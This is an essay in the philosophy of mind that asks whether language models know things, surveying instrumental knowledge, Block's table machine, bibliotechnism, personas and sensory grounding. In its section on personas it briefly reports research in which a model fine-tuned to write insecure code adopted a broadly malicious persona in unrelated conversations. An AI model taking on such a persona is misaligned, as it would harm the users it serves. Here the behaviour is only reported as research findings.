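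Yildirim and Paul also think that instrumental knowledge goes beyond the rules and patterns of a language. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues had argued that language models acquire formal linguistic competence, such as a command of grammar, but lack the functional competence that involves knowledge of the physical and social world. Yildirim and Paul reply that GPT-4 gave compelling answers to some of the examples that Mahowald and colleagues had considered. They doubt that the extra training after pretraining explains this, because such training alters only certain stages of the network and leaves most of the weights alone, and because a pretrained model can sometimes do as well when given a few worked examples in its prompt. The first reason is weaker, since some methods of further training adjust all the weights. The second is better evidence, because adding examples to a prompt doesn't change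 any weights.

To have knowledge in the ordinary sense, though, a model would need to represent part of the world, and it is not obvious how it could learn to do this by predicting text. Yildirim and Paul suggest that compression might make it possible. A network has far too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to find regularities that let it reproduce the text approximately. The people who wrote the text lived among physical objects and other people, so one efficient way to compress it would be to recover the structure of the things they wrote about. But a network can compress a text in many ways, and some would capture only patterns in the words. In 2023 Yildirim and Paul conceded that it took "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover the structure of the world, though they found some early experiments with board games and colour words encouraging.

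Yildirim and Paul think a network will probably have world models only to the extent that they help with tasks that come up often in training, because world models take a lot of computation. People limit their computation in a similar way. A rough mental simulation is enough to predict whether a spilled liquid will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a more detailed one. People planning a route through a maze also seem to represent only some of its walls. Yildirim and Paul therefore treat worldly knowledge as a matter of degree and expect a network's instrumental knowledge to include a limited amount of it. The network's answers should be accurate where a rough simulation is enough, and less accurate where a detailed one is needed.

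This does not fit their own example very well. Even a very crude simulation could determine whether a ball will stay on a box, and any simulation would treat a ball and a sphere alike. The difference between the two questions was how common the words are. If frequency explains the error, GPT-4 was using no world model, not even a coarse one, for the question about the sphere.

### Paul's later account

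Paul has since developed the idea on her own. In *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, a lecture to neuroscientists, Paul (2024) suggested that a language model can be thought of as realising a certain type of mind along with a certain type of knowledge. The 2023 article had credited models with knowledge without saying that they had minds. In a 2026 paper, she supplied versions of the conditions that the earlier definition had left out.

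Paul begins with the idea that knowledge is information that guides action. For example, a person who knows that the shop shuts at six uses that information to decide when to leave the house. On this view, a system that never did anything could not know anything, so Paul needs a sense in which a language model acts. She argues that it acts by generating language, which serves as its instrument. Information about Canberra guides a model's action if it affects what the model writes about Australia.

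The account also has counterparts to belief and justification. Paul uses "instrumental belief" for something that guides what a model writes as a belief would, without claiming that the model is convinced of anything in the way a person is. Instead of a justification that the knower could put into words, she requires reliable proper use of the instrument. So a model would instrumentally know that Canberra is the capital of Australia if that is true, the model instrumentally believes it, and the answer comes from using language generation properly and in a way that reliably succeeds.

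The word "proper" lets the account handle a chatbot that writes lines for a character who thinks Australia's capital is Sydney, because writing a character's lines is not the use of language that matters for knowing facts. But something has to settle which use is proper. If the engineers and users settle it, the standard for a model's knowledge comes from other people's purposes. If the model settles it, it must have purposes of its own, which many critics deny. The account also still faces the generality problem, since someone has to say which use of language must be reliable.

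Paul intends this notion of knowledge to be broad. Her taxonomy of knowers runs from *C. elegans*, a roundworm with only a few hundred nerve cells, to language models. A theory that required knowers to reflect on their reasons would exclude the worm, and probably most animals. Paul can count the worm as knowing something because information guides what it does, and then ask how its knowledge differs from that of a person or a chatbot.

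### Why doesn't a thermostat know the temperature?

A broad notion of knowledge may count too many systems as knowing something. A thermostat registers that the room is at 17 degrees and turns on the heating. It carries information that guides what it does, it is usually right, and everyone agrees on its proper use. Paul does not want to say that it knows how warm the room is, and she excludes it because it isn't flexible.

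Whether this exclusion is principled depends on what flexibility involves. Having many different responses isn't enough. A modern thermostat may follow a weekly schedule, respond to humidity and shut off when someone opens a window, and adding more such functions would not make it a knower. Learning is a better candidate. *C. elegans* learns, since it tends to move towards temperatures at which it has found food and away from those at which it has starved. But some thermostats also learn, by adjusting their schedule to a household's habits. If the test were learning after manufacture, a learning thermostat might do better than a chatbot, whose weights stay fixed.

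A third possibility is that information is flexible when a system can combine it with other information and use it in many ways, for different goals. Someone who knows that it is cold outside can fetch a coat, warn a friend or put off planting tomatoes. A thermostat's reading can only switch the heating on or off. This criterion is less ad hoc than the other two, because philosophers have long thought that beliefs characteristically combine with other beliefs and with many different desires. It also suits language models, which can use what they have stored about Canberra to answer a question, correct a false claim, set a quiz or plan a tour of Australia's government buildings. The worm does much less well. Its response to a temperature varies with what has happened to it there, but it is hard to think of many other ways it can use the information. So the kind of flexibility that most clearly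 separates chatbots from thermostats might also exclude the simplest animal in Paul's taxonomy, or leave it only slightly ahead of the thermostat.

Paul could accept that flexibility comes in degrees and that no exact amount of it is enough for knowledge. The boundary would then be vague, but it need not be arbitrary, just as some people are definitely tall even though there is no precise height at which a person becomes tall. She could also deny that thermostats know anything, because a short rule ("below 19 degrees, heat on") fully describes how one behaves, and crediting it with knowledge would add nothing. No such rule is available for a chatbot. This defence works for the extreme cases, but it doesn't settle whether the worm or a thermostat that learns knows anything, and it comes close to interpretationism.

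### Are language models just tools?

Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole project in *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 letter to the same journal. Mariel Goddu studies how children learn about causes, and Alva Noë and Evan Thompson are philosophers who have argued that the mind depends on what living bodies do. They object that Yildirim and Paul's article treats language models as agents when they are models, and that it suggests a system could come to understand causes just by predicting.

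The first complaint rests on comparing language models to maps and abacuses. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use these tools, but the tools have none. Goddu and colleagues add that maps are not even ignorant, because they aren't the sort of thing that could know: a map has no destination to reach, and an abacus has no debts to pay. Goddu and colleagues think the same is true of language models, and that ChatGPT seems to write a first draft only because its designers built it to resemble a person who writes.

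The fact that people build and use chatbots as tools doesn't show that chatbots know nothing, since something can be useful to others and still be a knower. People breed and train guide dogs to get their owners around safely, and the dogs still know the way home. To rule out knowledge, one has to say that a chatbot is merely a tool, with no point of view or goals of its own. If the only support for this claim is that chatbots belong with maps and abacuses, the argument assumes its conclusion, because anyone who credits a chatbot with knowledge thinks it differs from a map in the relevant way. One obvious difference is that a map-reader has to work out the route herself, whereas a chatbot can produce directions to a place nobody has asked about before.

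A pocket calculator would have been a harder case for Yildirim and Paul. It produces answers without help, even to sums nobody has done before, yet few people think it knows any arithmetic. So producing correct answers is not enough for knowledge. Paul can say a calculator lacks flexibility, but Goddu and colleagues can reply that a chatbot is just a more versatile calculator.

They also argue that a model of something does not become the thing it models. This is obviously right for many things, such as storms, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But a machine that simulates adding two numbers and gives the correct sum has added them. The general point about models therefore does not settle whether a machine that simulates knowing something knows it. A reliabilist who thought that belief consists in the right pattern of information and response might say that it does, as with addition,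 while those who tie knowledge to the needs of a living creature will say that it does not.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object to critics who call language models "just" some simple thing without specifying which capacities the models lack or showing that they lack them. Part of the letter by Goddu and colleagues is open to this criticism, for example where it describes language models as linking empty tokens according to probabilities. But Goddu and colleagues do name two missing capacities, acting on one's own goals and understanding what it is to make something happen. Adding the first means the tool argument no longer assumes its conclusion. The argument is then that only a creature with interests of its own can know things, that language models have no such interests, and that they therefore know nothing. The disagreement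 is then mostly about the first premise, which the comparison with maps illustrates but does not support.

Yildirim and Paul published a response to the letter. Their original article already contains part of an answer, since it defines instrumental knowledge by what a system can do and does not require the system to want anything. The objection is a bigger problem for Paul's 2026 account. If knowledge is information that guides action, and a language model performs no actions, then the model's information is not knowledge.

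### Systems that act over many steps

Goddu and colleagues think that language models perform no actions. They first say that the models carry out our tasks and not their own, then correct this to say that the models "do not really do anything at all".

In 2024 most people used a chatbot by typing a question and reading the reply, which could be described as a person operating a device. That description fits less well for the coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss. Asked to repair a program, such an agent might run it, find that a test fails, change a file and run the test again. If the change has made things worse, the agent might undo it and try something else. The user may be asleep throughout, and it would be odd to say that she changed the file in the way that she moves beads on an abacus.

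But the letter's main point does not depend on the number of steps. An autopilot makes thousands of corrections during a flight, each responding to the results of earlier ones, and most people would still say that the pilots and the airline are the agents. Goddu and colleagues can say the same about the coding agent, because it is repairing somebody else's program and has nothing at stake if the repair fails.

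These systems are good evidence against the claim that language models do nothing, but not against the claim that they have no tasks of their own. The argument then depends on the second claim, and it needs the further premise that one can't know anything in the course of a task unless the task is one's own. But people often work on tasks that others have set and that they don't care about, and a bored clerk who files tax returns still knows which ones are late. Goddu and colleagues would answer that the clerk has many other concerns, and that her knowledge belongs to a life in which things matter to her. This may be true of everyone who has ever known anything, but until recently the only candidates for knowledge were living things, which all have needs, so it is weak evidence that knowledge requires needs. The argument would be stronger if its proponents could identify something that knowers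 do and that a system without needs could not do.

### Can prediction teach a system about causes?

The letter's other complaint begins with the term "instrumental knowledge", which Goddu and colleagues think Yildirim and Paul have misused. Psychologists who study animal learning use "instrumental" for learning how one's actions affect what happens, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. This differs from learning that one event tends to follow another, which Goddu and colleagues think is all a language model does. The complaint about the term is fair, but Yildirim and Paul could resolve it by choosing another word.

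The substantive objection is about causes. Suppose you see lights on a wall turn green, yellow, red, then green, yellow, red again. You can predict that green will come next without knowing that the colours come from a traffic light outside the window, or what would make them stop. According to Goddu and colleagues, a system could not get the notion of making or doing something from prediction alone, however many observations it had. They cite research in developmental psychology suggesting that people get this notion from their own goal-directed actions and from watching other people's.

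The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work they cite, has a notation for the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen:

P(green next | red now) compared with P(green next | do(red now))

The first is the probability of seeing green next, given that one sees red. For the lights on the wall it is close to 1. The second is the probability of green next if someone makes the wall red, say by shining a red torch at it while the traffic light is showing green. The torch has no effect on the traffic light, so the usual order is no reason to expect green after the torch's red. The two probabilities can be quite different, and someone who only watches the wall can learn only the first.

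The objection is right about the lights, because the colours would look the same whether they came from a traffic light or a projector, however long one watched. But the text that a language model learns from includes repair manuals, reports of experiments and stories in which someone cuts the power and a room goes dark. To predict how such passages continue, a model has to keep track of what people say happens when someone intervenes. People also learn about causes from testimony. Almost everyone who knows that a virus causes measles learned it from others rather than by experiment. Goddu and colleagues could reply that a reader understands the testimony only because she already knows from her own actions what it is to make something happen. The causal objection depends on this claim. The developmental evidence supports the view that children acquire the notion this way, but it can't show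 that this is the only way. Experiments on whether models learn about causes from text bear on that question more directly.

The claim that language models only guess what comes next is true, at best, of base models. A chatbot's posttraining also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some of its own answers. This is much closer to the rat and its lever than to someone watching lights on a wall, because what the system does affects what happens next. It may still fall short of instrumental learning in the psychologists' sense, which requires the animal to appreciate the connection between its action and the outcome. Adjusting the weights could make an answer more likely without the model representing why.

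However, if Goddu and colleagues are right that models have no grasp of causes, then models lack worldly knowledge of balls and boxes. But Yildirim and Paul had already called it a leap of faith to credit models with causal representations, and they do not require such representations for instrumental knowledge. It is also unclear why someone must understand causes to know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Goddu and colleagues do say that the notion of making or doing is the basis of our knowledge of the world. If they mean that nobody can know any fact without that notion, this would explain why their title denies models all knowledge. But the traffic light example supports only the narrower conclusion that prediction does not give a system knowledge of causes. The wider conclusion that models know nothing still depends on the claim that language models are not agents.

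### A discovery or a definition?

Yildirim and Paul write as if they had discovered something. They describe a conceptual revolution in what we take knowledge to involve, and suggest that instrumental knowledge may be a new kind of knowledge created by developments in AI. A critic could say that they have merely defined a term. If "instrumental knowledge" means knowledge that a system has through its abilities, and language models have those abilities, then it follows without any further discovery that they have instrumental knowledge.

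Nobody could have known in advance that a network trained to predict text would be able to summarise, translate and answer questions about geography. A model that answered at random would not have met the definition. Paul's later account also requires flexible, action-guiding information, which a model might lack because no state in it guides its answers about Canberra across different tasks.

But these abilities may not be a kind of *knowledge*. Adding an adjective to a noun doesn't always name a kind of that thing. A toy duck, unlike a wild duck, is not a kind of duck. Goddu and colleagues in effect think that "instrumental" in "instrumental knowledge" works like "toy", since they call ChatGPT a pretend subject. To show that it works like "wild", one would have to identify what all knowledge has in common and show that models have it. The 2023 article doesn't do this. It lists how to formalise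 instrumental knowledge among its outstanding questions, and it relies on the ordinary notion of knowledge to explain worldly knowledge.

Paul's 2026 account does identify what the kinds of knowledge have in common, which is that information guides action. This is an improvement because people, worms and chatbots can then be knowers for the same reason and still differ in how they come to know things. But the ordinary word "know" doesn't clearly apply to a roundworm, and epistemologists who require reasons or conscious conviction will say that Paul has described something more basic than knowledge. She can answer that her notion groups together things that are alike in an important respect, and that this is a good reason to use the word her way. That may well be a good reason to adopt her definition, but it doesn't show that the definition was correct all along.

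Even a stipulated distinction can be useful if it helps predict what a system will get wrong. Yildirim and Paul's distinction implies that a model whose success depends on familiar phrasing should make mistakes when the phrasing is unusual, while a model that uses an adequate representation of the objects should not. A critic who denies that either model knows anything could also test this prediction.

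## Should the test for knowledge depend on the kind of system?

Yildirim and Paul apply one standard to a chatbot's knowledge of Canberra and another to a person's. Some people find this natural, while others suspect a double standard. "It depends on the kind of system" can mean at least three things, and only some of them involve changing the test.

### Three kinds of dependence

On one view, the word "know" means something different when people apply it to machines. Yildirim and Paul hold a version of this view, because they give instrumental knowledge its own definition. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, ask whether language models have justified true belief and, if not, whether one can credit them with some other form of knowledge. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking her friend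 Bob which country is south of Rwanda. He says Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple chatbot, and gets the same answer. Alice might reasonably remark that both knew, but Shanahan asks whether "know" has the same sense in the two cases.

If a word has two meanings, using it once for both tends to sound like a joke, as in "The suitcase and the comedy were both light." "Bob and BOT both knew" doesn't sound like a joke, which suggests that "know" has one meaning here. The evidence is weak, though, since "My husband and my phone both think we're in the car park" also sounds fine, and few people believe that phones think.

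A second claim is that all systems must meet the same condition for knowledge but do so by different mechanisms, much as birds and aeroplanes both fly. Reliabilists and interpretationists usually hold this, as does Paul in her later account, where worms, people and chatbots all know things because information guides what they do. On this view, the same test can call for different evidence. To find out whether a process is reliable, one might check eyesight for a person and training text for a model.

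The third claim is that some kinds of system know nothing, whatever they do. Hussain and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which only humans can have cognition, by definition. They accept that this view is logically valid but think it is unproductive, because research on animals advanced when scientists began describing animals in terms previously reserved for people.

Goddu and colleagues exclude language models because they think knowledge belongs to embodied organisms with goals of their own. Whether this is exclusion by kind depends on what they would say about a machine that had needs and acted to meet them. If they would accept it as a possible knower, they apply one condition to everything and think that current models fail it. If they would reject it because it was not alive, they would have to explain what life adds. Millière and Buckner describe a view called biological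 naturalism, which ties consciousness to the workings of living, metabolising bodies. That view would explain the rejection only if knowledge requires consciousness, which needs a separate argument.

### Six answers to one question

Suppose a woman wants to know the capital of Australia and gets the answer "Canberra" in six ways. She reads it in a printed atlas. She types the question into a machine that looks it up in a giant table and prints the reply its makers wrote beside it. She uses a search engine, which lists web pages containing her words. She asks a text-only model, which generates the answer from its weights. She asks another model, which searches the web, reads a page and reports the answer. She asks a friend.

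We can apply four tests to these answerers. One comes from interpretationism, which draws heavily on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance predicts an entity's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Shanahan). For example, a player can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and can see the board. For an interpretationist, a system has beliefs if explaining its behaviour this way works well enough, and better than simpler alternatives.

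Reliabilism requires a belief produced by a reliable process. An inner-processing test requires the system to reach its answer in the right way, for instance by combining pieces of information that it can also use for other purposes. Under an agency test, only something with goals of its own can know anything.

| Answerer | Interpretationism | Reliabilism | Inner processing | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
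| Printed atlas | No, since it has no behaviour to explain | No, since it has no beliefs | No | No |
| Table of stored replies | Yes, if only behaviour counts | Only if it has beliefs | No | No |
| Search engine | Probably not, since matching words to pages explains its results | No, on most views of belief | Probably not | No |
| Text-only model | Probably, if its answers are consistent enough | Yes, if it has beliefs and the relevant process is reliable | Depends on how it produces the answer | No, if the goals must be its own |
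| Model that looks it up | Probably, on the same condition | Yes, on the same conditions, but the process now includes the search | Depends on how it chooses and uses the page | Perhaps, on a weak notion of agency |
| Person | Yes | Yes, if she learned it from a good source | Yes | Yes |

All four tests exclude the atlas and admit the friend without a special clause about paper or people. A single test can treat systems very differently without being a double standard, which counts in favour of the second claim.

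The search engine fails the test mainly because its results have a simpler explanation, which is that it matches words. If the woman types "Sydney capital of Australia", she may get pages that say Sydney is the capital, but word matching explains this better than the engine changing its mind. An engine that also writes a summary of what it finds is closer to the model that looks things up.

A friend who looks up a country's capital on her phone knows it afterwards, even if she didn't before, so looking something up is compatible with knowing it. For a reliabilist, however, a lookup adds steps that can go wrong. Suppose a model picks an accurate page 95% of the time and reads an accurate page correctly 98% of the time. If it never gets the right answer by luck, it will be right about 93% of the time (0.95 × 0.98), however good the best pages are.

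Whether the model that looks things up counts as an agent depends on what agency requires. Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin thinks having desires takes more, including a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, whereas most of these systems get their goals from designers. So someone who thinks knowledge requires agency needs to say whether the knower must have desires or only pursue a goal.

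### Block's machine

The table of stored replies comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981 to challenge the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Block imagined a machine with a database of every possible exchange. It searches for whatever the user has typed and prints the matching reply. If its makers had written sensible replies throughout, the machine would converse as well as a person does. But because it only copies what they wrote, the intelligence in the replies seems to belong to the makers. Similarly, the person who wrote "Canberra" in the table knew the capital, but the machine apparently doesn't, so giving the answers a knower would give is not enough for knowledge.

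Nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only one string in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, the table would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. This doesn't save the claim that knowing is just a matter of behaviour, because an account of knowledge should also be right about machines we can only imagine. But it does make behaviour better evidence of knowledge, because a real system that converses well on almost any subject can't be using such a table and must be using a more compact method.

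An interpretationist could accept that Block's machine knows the capital, though few people find that believable. She could instead say that attributing beliefs to the machine predicts its replies but doesn't explain them, because the real explanation is that somebody wrote the replies down. This is more plausible, but it makes knowledge depend partly on what happens inside the system, and part of interpretationism's appeal was that it seemed to avoid that.

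Language models are not tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models memorise some passages word for word, but also that they write text found nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The Canberra question is a poor test of the difference because the training text must contain the answer many times. A model might produce that answer by rote and still do something cleverer when asked to compare Canberra with Brasília.

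The table's flaw is that its entries are unconnected, not that they are stored, since people recall capitals from memory too. If the makers wrote "Sydney" beside one question by mistake, every other reply would stay the same. A friend who came to believe that Sydney was the capital would also change her mind about where parliament sits and where to look for the embassies. To see how far a language model resembles the friend, one could use a technique that Shanahan mentions, published by Meng and colleagues in 2022, for editing the factual associations a model has stored. If an edit changed the answer to only one wording of a question, the stored fact would be rather like an entry in the table. If it also changed the model's answers about parliament and the embassies, the stored fact would be more like the friend's belief.

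Research on the internals of neural networks points to processes that Block's table lacks. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives a simplified account of how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Later stages combine the two names into a representation of the basketball player and retrieve what the weights associate with him. Attention then carries that information to the end of the phrase, where the model predicts "basketball". Block's machine does not combine the two names, because somebody has already written the whole reply.

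A more careful sceptic can accept all this and still hold a view that Millière and Buckner describe, that models go beyond memorised text only by filling in the gaps between similar examples and do badly when a task is very different from them. The evidence includes failures on small variations of familiar puzzles. Some models that could solve advanced mathematical problems still failed on altered versions of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Such a model is not a table, but its success may depend more on the questions being familiar than its scores suggest. So the requirement on inner processing is probably a matter of degree, and a model could meet it for some facts but not others.

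### Does predicting words rule out knowing facts?

Some critics think we don't need to look inside a language model, because we already know that it predicts the next token. In a well-known version of this argument, Shanahan says that someone who gives a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good answer for "Twinkle, twinkle".

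Shanahan grants that a model might know which words tend to follow which. But he calls it a profound category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim that anyone could know to be true.

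He is right that these are different things to know, but a system that predicts the word may also know the fact. A quiz contestant who fills the blank in "The capital of Australia is __" is choosing a word to complete a sentence, and she can do it because she knows the capital. A model might also arrive at the word through something that represents the fact, or it might not. The description "predicts the next token" is true in both cases, so we can't infer from it whether the model represents the fact.

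The argument is open to Millière and Buckner's charge of a redescription fallacy, which is that it confuses what shaped a system with what the system does. Hussain and colleagues make the same point by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favours creatures that leave descendants, so by the same reasoning humans would be "just next-child producers" and could not be doing astronomy. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, but not that training on text has produced one that knows things. Hussain and colleagues also allow that the environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than the text that models learn from.

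Shanahan anticipated part of this reply. He considers whether a network that learns to predict text well enough might develop mechanisms that deserve the name "knowledge", but he argues that no such mechanism could be sensitive to truth, because the bare model has nothing outside the text to check its words against. He thinks this remains true after posttraining, which only makes the model predict words that the people rating its answers would approve of.

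Raters may contribute more than that answer suggests. If they check facts and reward accuracy, their approval depends partly on how the world is. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that such training can select internal states because they help produce accurate answers, and so give those states the function of representing the world. A child who learns capitals from a teacher's ticks and crosses is at first in a similar position. Unlike the system, she can later open an atlas and discover that her teacher was wrong.

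Shanahan argues that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless the believer can revise its beliefs in the light of evidence. This is a serious requirement, but it has little to do with prediction, since a system could meet it or fail it whatever its training objective was. Shanahan himself says that the nature of the finished product matters more than the process that made it, which seems a good reason to examine the product instead of arguing from the objective.

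### Libraries and librarians

Critics of machine knowledge also need another explanation for why chatbots behave so much like things with beliefs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors propose that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) calls this view bibliotechnism. A librarian may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, whereas a library only contains that fact.

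Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can account for novel sentences. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original words did, even if the page blew into a faulty copier and nobody meant to copy it. New sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way. For example, a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false and may never have been written before, but it has meaning because its name and grammar both come from human writing. The program obviously has no beliefs or intentions of its own.

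Newly coined names are harder to explain this way. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters, calls the left-hand tower "Velm", and keeps using the name correctly. Nobody had used "Velm" for that tower before, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model meant to name the tower and has beliefs about it. A bibliotechnist can complicate her theory to cover such cases, but the theory then predicts less and loses much of its appeal.

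The step from a good explanation to real beliefs relies on interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald do not claim to have proved interpretationism, only that anyone who gives it some credence should count the names as evidence. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that interpretationism is true. If it is, she thinks that coined names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 50% to 80%. If it isn't, the probability stays at 20%. Her overall probability then rises from 32% to 44%:

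Before: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

After: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

The argument won't move readers who are certain that interpretationism is false, since they would stay at 20%. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the opposite position, that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires, though people can still gain knowledge from what they produce. Millière and Buckner describe an intermediate explanation, suggested by Jessica Pepp, that a model might refer to something new through a primitive capacity to have an object in mind, without full beliefs or intentions.

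Block's machine could also use "Velm" correctly if its makers had written the name into the right replies, but then the makers would have named the tower. So coined names are evidence of a model's beliefs only because we have independent reason to think that a model is not a lookup table like Block's machine. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only a belief about a tower within one conversation. It removes a general reason for denying that models have beliefs, namely that they only pass on other people's words, but the model might still be doing only that when it answers the question about Canberra.

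Paul objects that interpretationism is too coarse. In her ball-and-box example, the same belief would explain a person's answer and a chatbot's, even if only the person had pictured the objects. An interpretationist can reply that further questions would separate them, as the question about a sphere and a cube did for GPT-4. That reply works for this case. But if two systems gave the same answers to every question and still differed in how they reached them, the interpretationist's test could not distinguish them, and Paul wants an account of knowledge that can. Frank DeVita objects instead that interpretationism gives coherent stories about how AI systems behave but attributes too many mental states to them.

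### Which thing would be the knower?

People who say that the chatbot knows the capital rarely specify what they mean by "the chatbot". Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, meaning the network's design and trained weights, from the system that engineers build around it. In his example, a system called BOT puts hidden text before the user's question. The text introduces a conversation with "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives some sample questions and answers, and the bare model then continues the script. Shanahan thinks that a bare model can contain knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopaedia does. He thinks it at least makes sense to say that the whole system has beliefs, but he denies that this is true of a system as simple as BOT, which cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do.

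Adding a search tool to a model strengthens the case for treating the whole system as the knower. Suppose a vandal edits an online encyclopaedia to list Sydney as Australia's capital. One system might repeat the error. Another might compare the page with other pages and with the answer its model would have given without the search, then reject the false claim. The second system has some of the ability to revise beliefs, which Shanahan requires. Neither the model nor the search tool has this ability alone, so if anything here is the knower, it is the system that contains both. Shanahan accepts that the intentional stance becomes more compelling in such cases, but he remains cautious because these systems do not share the human way of life in which talk of belief developed.

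Shanahan's later writing is more open to machine minds. *Talking about large language models* (2024), the published version of his paper, still says that these systems are fundamentally unlike us. But in *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work, he calls them "exotic mind-like entities" and says that he is not taking a reductionist position. He says that basic chatbots can't find things out by interacting with the world, but that this limitation is not inherent, and that overcoming it would gradually make it more legitimate to speak literally of their beliefs. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since the 2022 version of the paper already allowed that a system based on a language model might in principle deserve such descriptions.

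Shanahan also came to describe chatbots as playing roles. When a chatbot seems to fear being shut down, he thinks it is playing a threatened AI like those in science fiction. On this view, the helpful assistant that answers questions about Australia is a character too. But the assistant answers real questions that nobody scripted, whereas Sherlock Holmes cannot tell anyone about a chemical that his author never wrote about. So even if "the assistant knows the capital" is true only within a fiction, as "Sherlock Holmes knows chemistry" is, something other than the character has to account for the assistant's correct answers.

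Beckmann and Butlin take the characters, or personas, more seriously. They describe research that found directions in a network's activations corresponding to persona traits. In other experiments, researchers further trained a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and it adopted a broadly malicious persona in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a persona is a promising candidate for the thing that has a mind. The findings suggest that a persona can be a stable feature of how a model works. But stability is not enough to make a persona a knower, and the same model can play one character who says Australia's capital is Canberra and another who is sure it's Sydney.

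The hardware is a poor candidate for the system that knows something, because different data centres may process successive messages in one conversation, and a single chip may handle several people's conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore defend what they call the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. They report that Chalmers prefers the thread, which can continue even when the company switches models partway through the conversation.

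Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation except its transcript and the model's weights. He calls the apparent partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model also stores the results of its processing at each token and draws on them later. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). Each link carries 128 numbers, so together they carry far more data than the transcript contains. However, a company could delete these stored results and recompute them from the transcript and the weights, so Birch can say they add nothing new. Beckmann and Butlin could reply that persistence depends on how earlier processing actually affects later processing, not on whether someone could reconstruct it.

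For some facts, it hardly matters whether we credit the model, each virtual instance or the whole system with the knowledge. If a model's weights reliably lead it to answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, it will do so in every conversation. Now suppose a user mentions that her car is green. The instance in that conversation can use the information, but the model's weights have not changed and other conversations start without it. If the product saves a note and consults it a week later, the whole system still has the information even though the first conversation has ended. So "the chatbot knows that my car is green" may be true of the system and false of the model, whatever one's theory of knowledge.

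## Can a system without senses know about the world?

When a user tells a chatbot that her car is green, she has seen the car and the chatbot has not. A text-only model is in this position with everything it writes about, and many critics think this is enough to show that it knows nothing about cars, colours or gardens. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines a well-known argument of this kind, which is about thought in general. He sets it out as follows:

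1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers counts believing as a kind of thinking. So if the argument works, it also rules out knowledge, provided that knowing something involves believing it. One could reject premise 1 by treating text input as a sense, but Chalmers mainly argues against premise 2.

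### Could anything think without senses?

The idea that thought depends on the senses is old. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, and Hume thought that all our simple ideas derive from impressions. Chalmers interprets premise 2 generously, which makes counterexamples harder to find. On his reading, a thinker needs only to have been able to sense at some time, so someone who lost all her senses could go on thinking. Sensing can be an input from outside, a sensory experience, a picture-like inner representation or awareness of one's own body.

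But the premise covers every possible thinker, so a single possible counterexample would refute it. (Aquinas applied it only to humans, since he believed that angels think without senses.) Chalmers proposes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a "floating man" who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his sight veiled and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would be sure that he existed, though not that he had limbs. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see and feel if circumstances allowed.

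There are probably no human pure thinkers, meaning people who think without ever having had senses. Helen Keller, who is sometimes mentioned as an example, had touch, taste and smell, and she was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks that a human born without any senses would very likely never learn to think. He therefore imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that thinks about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.

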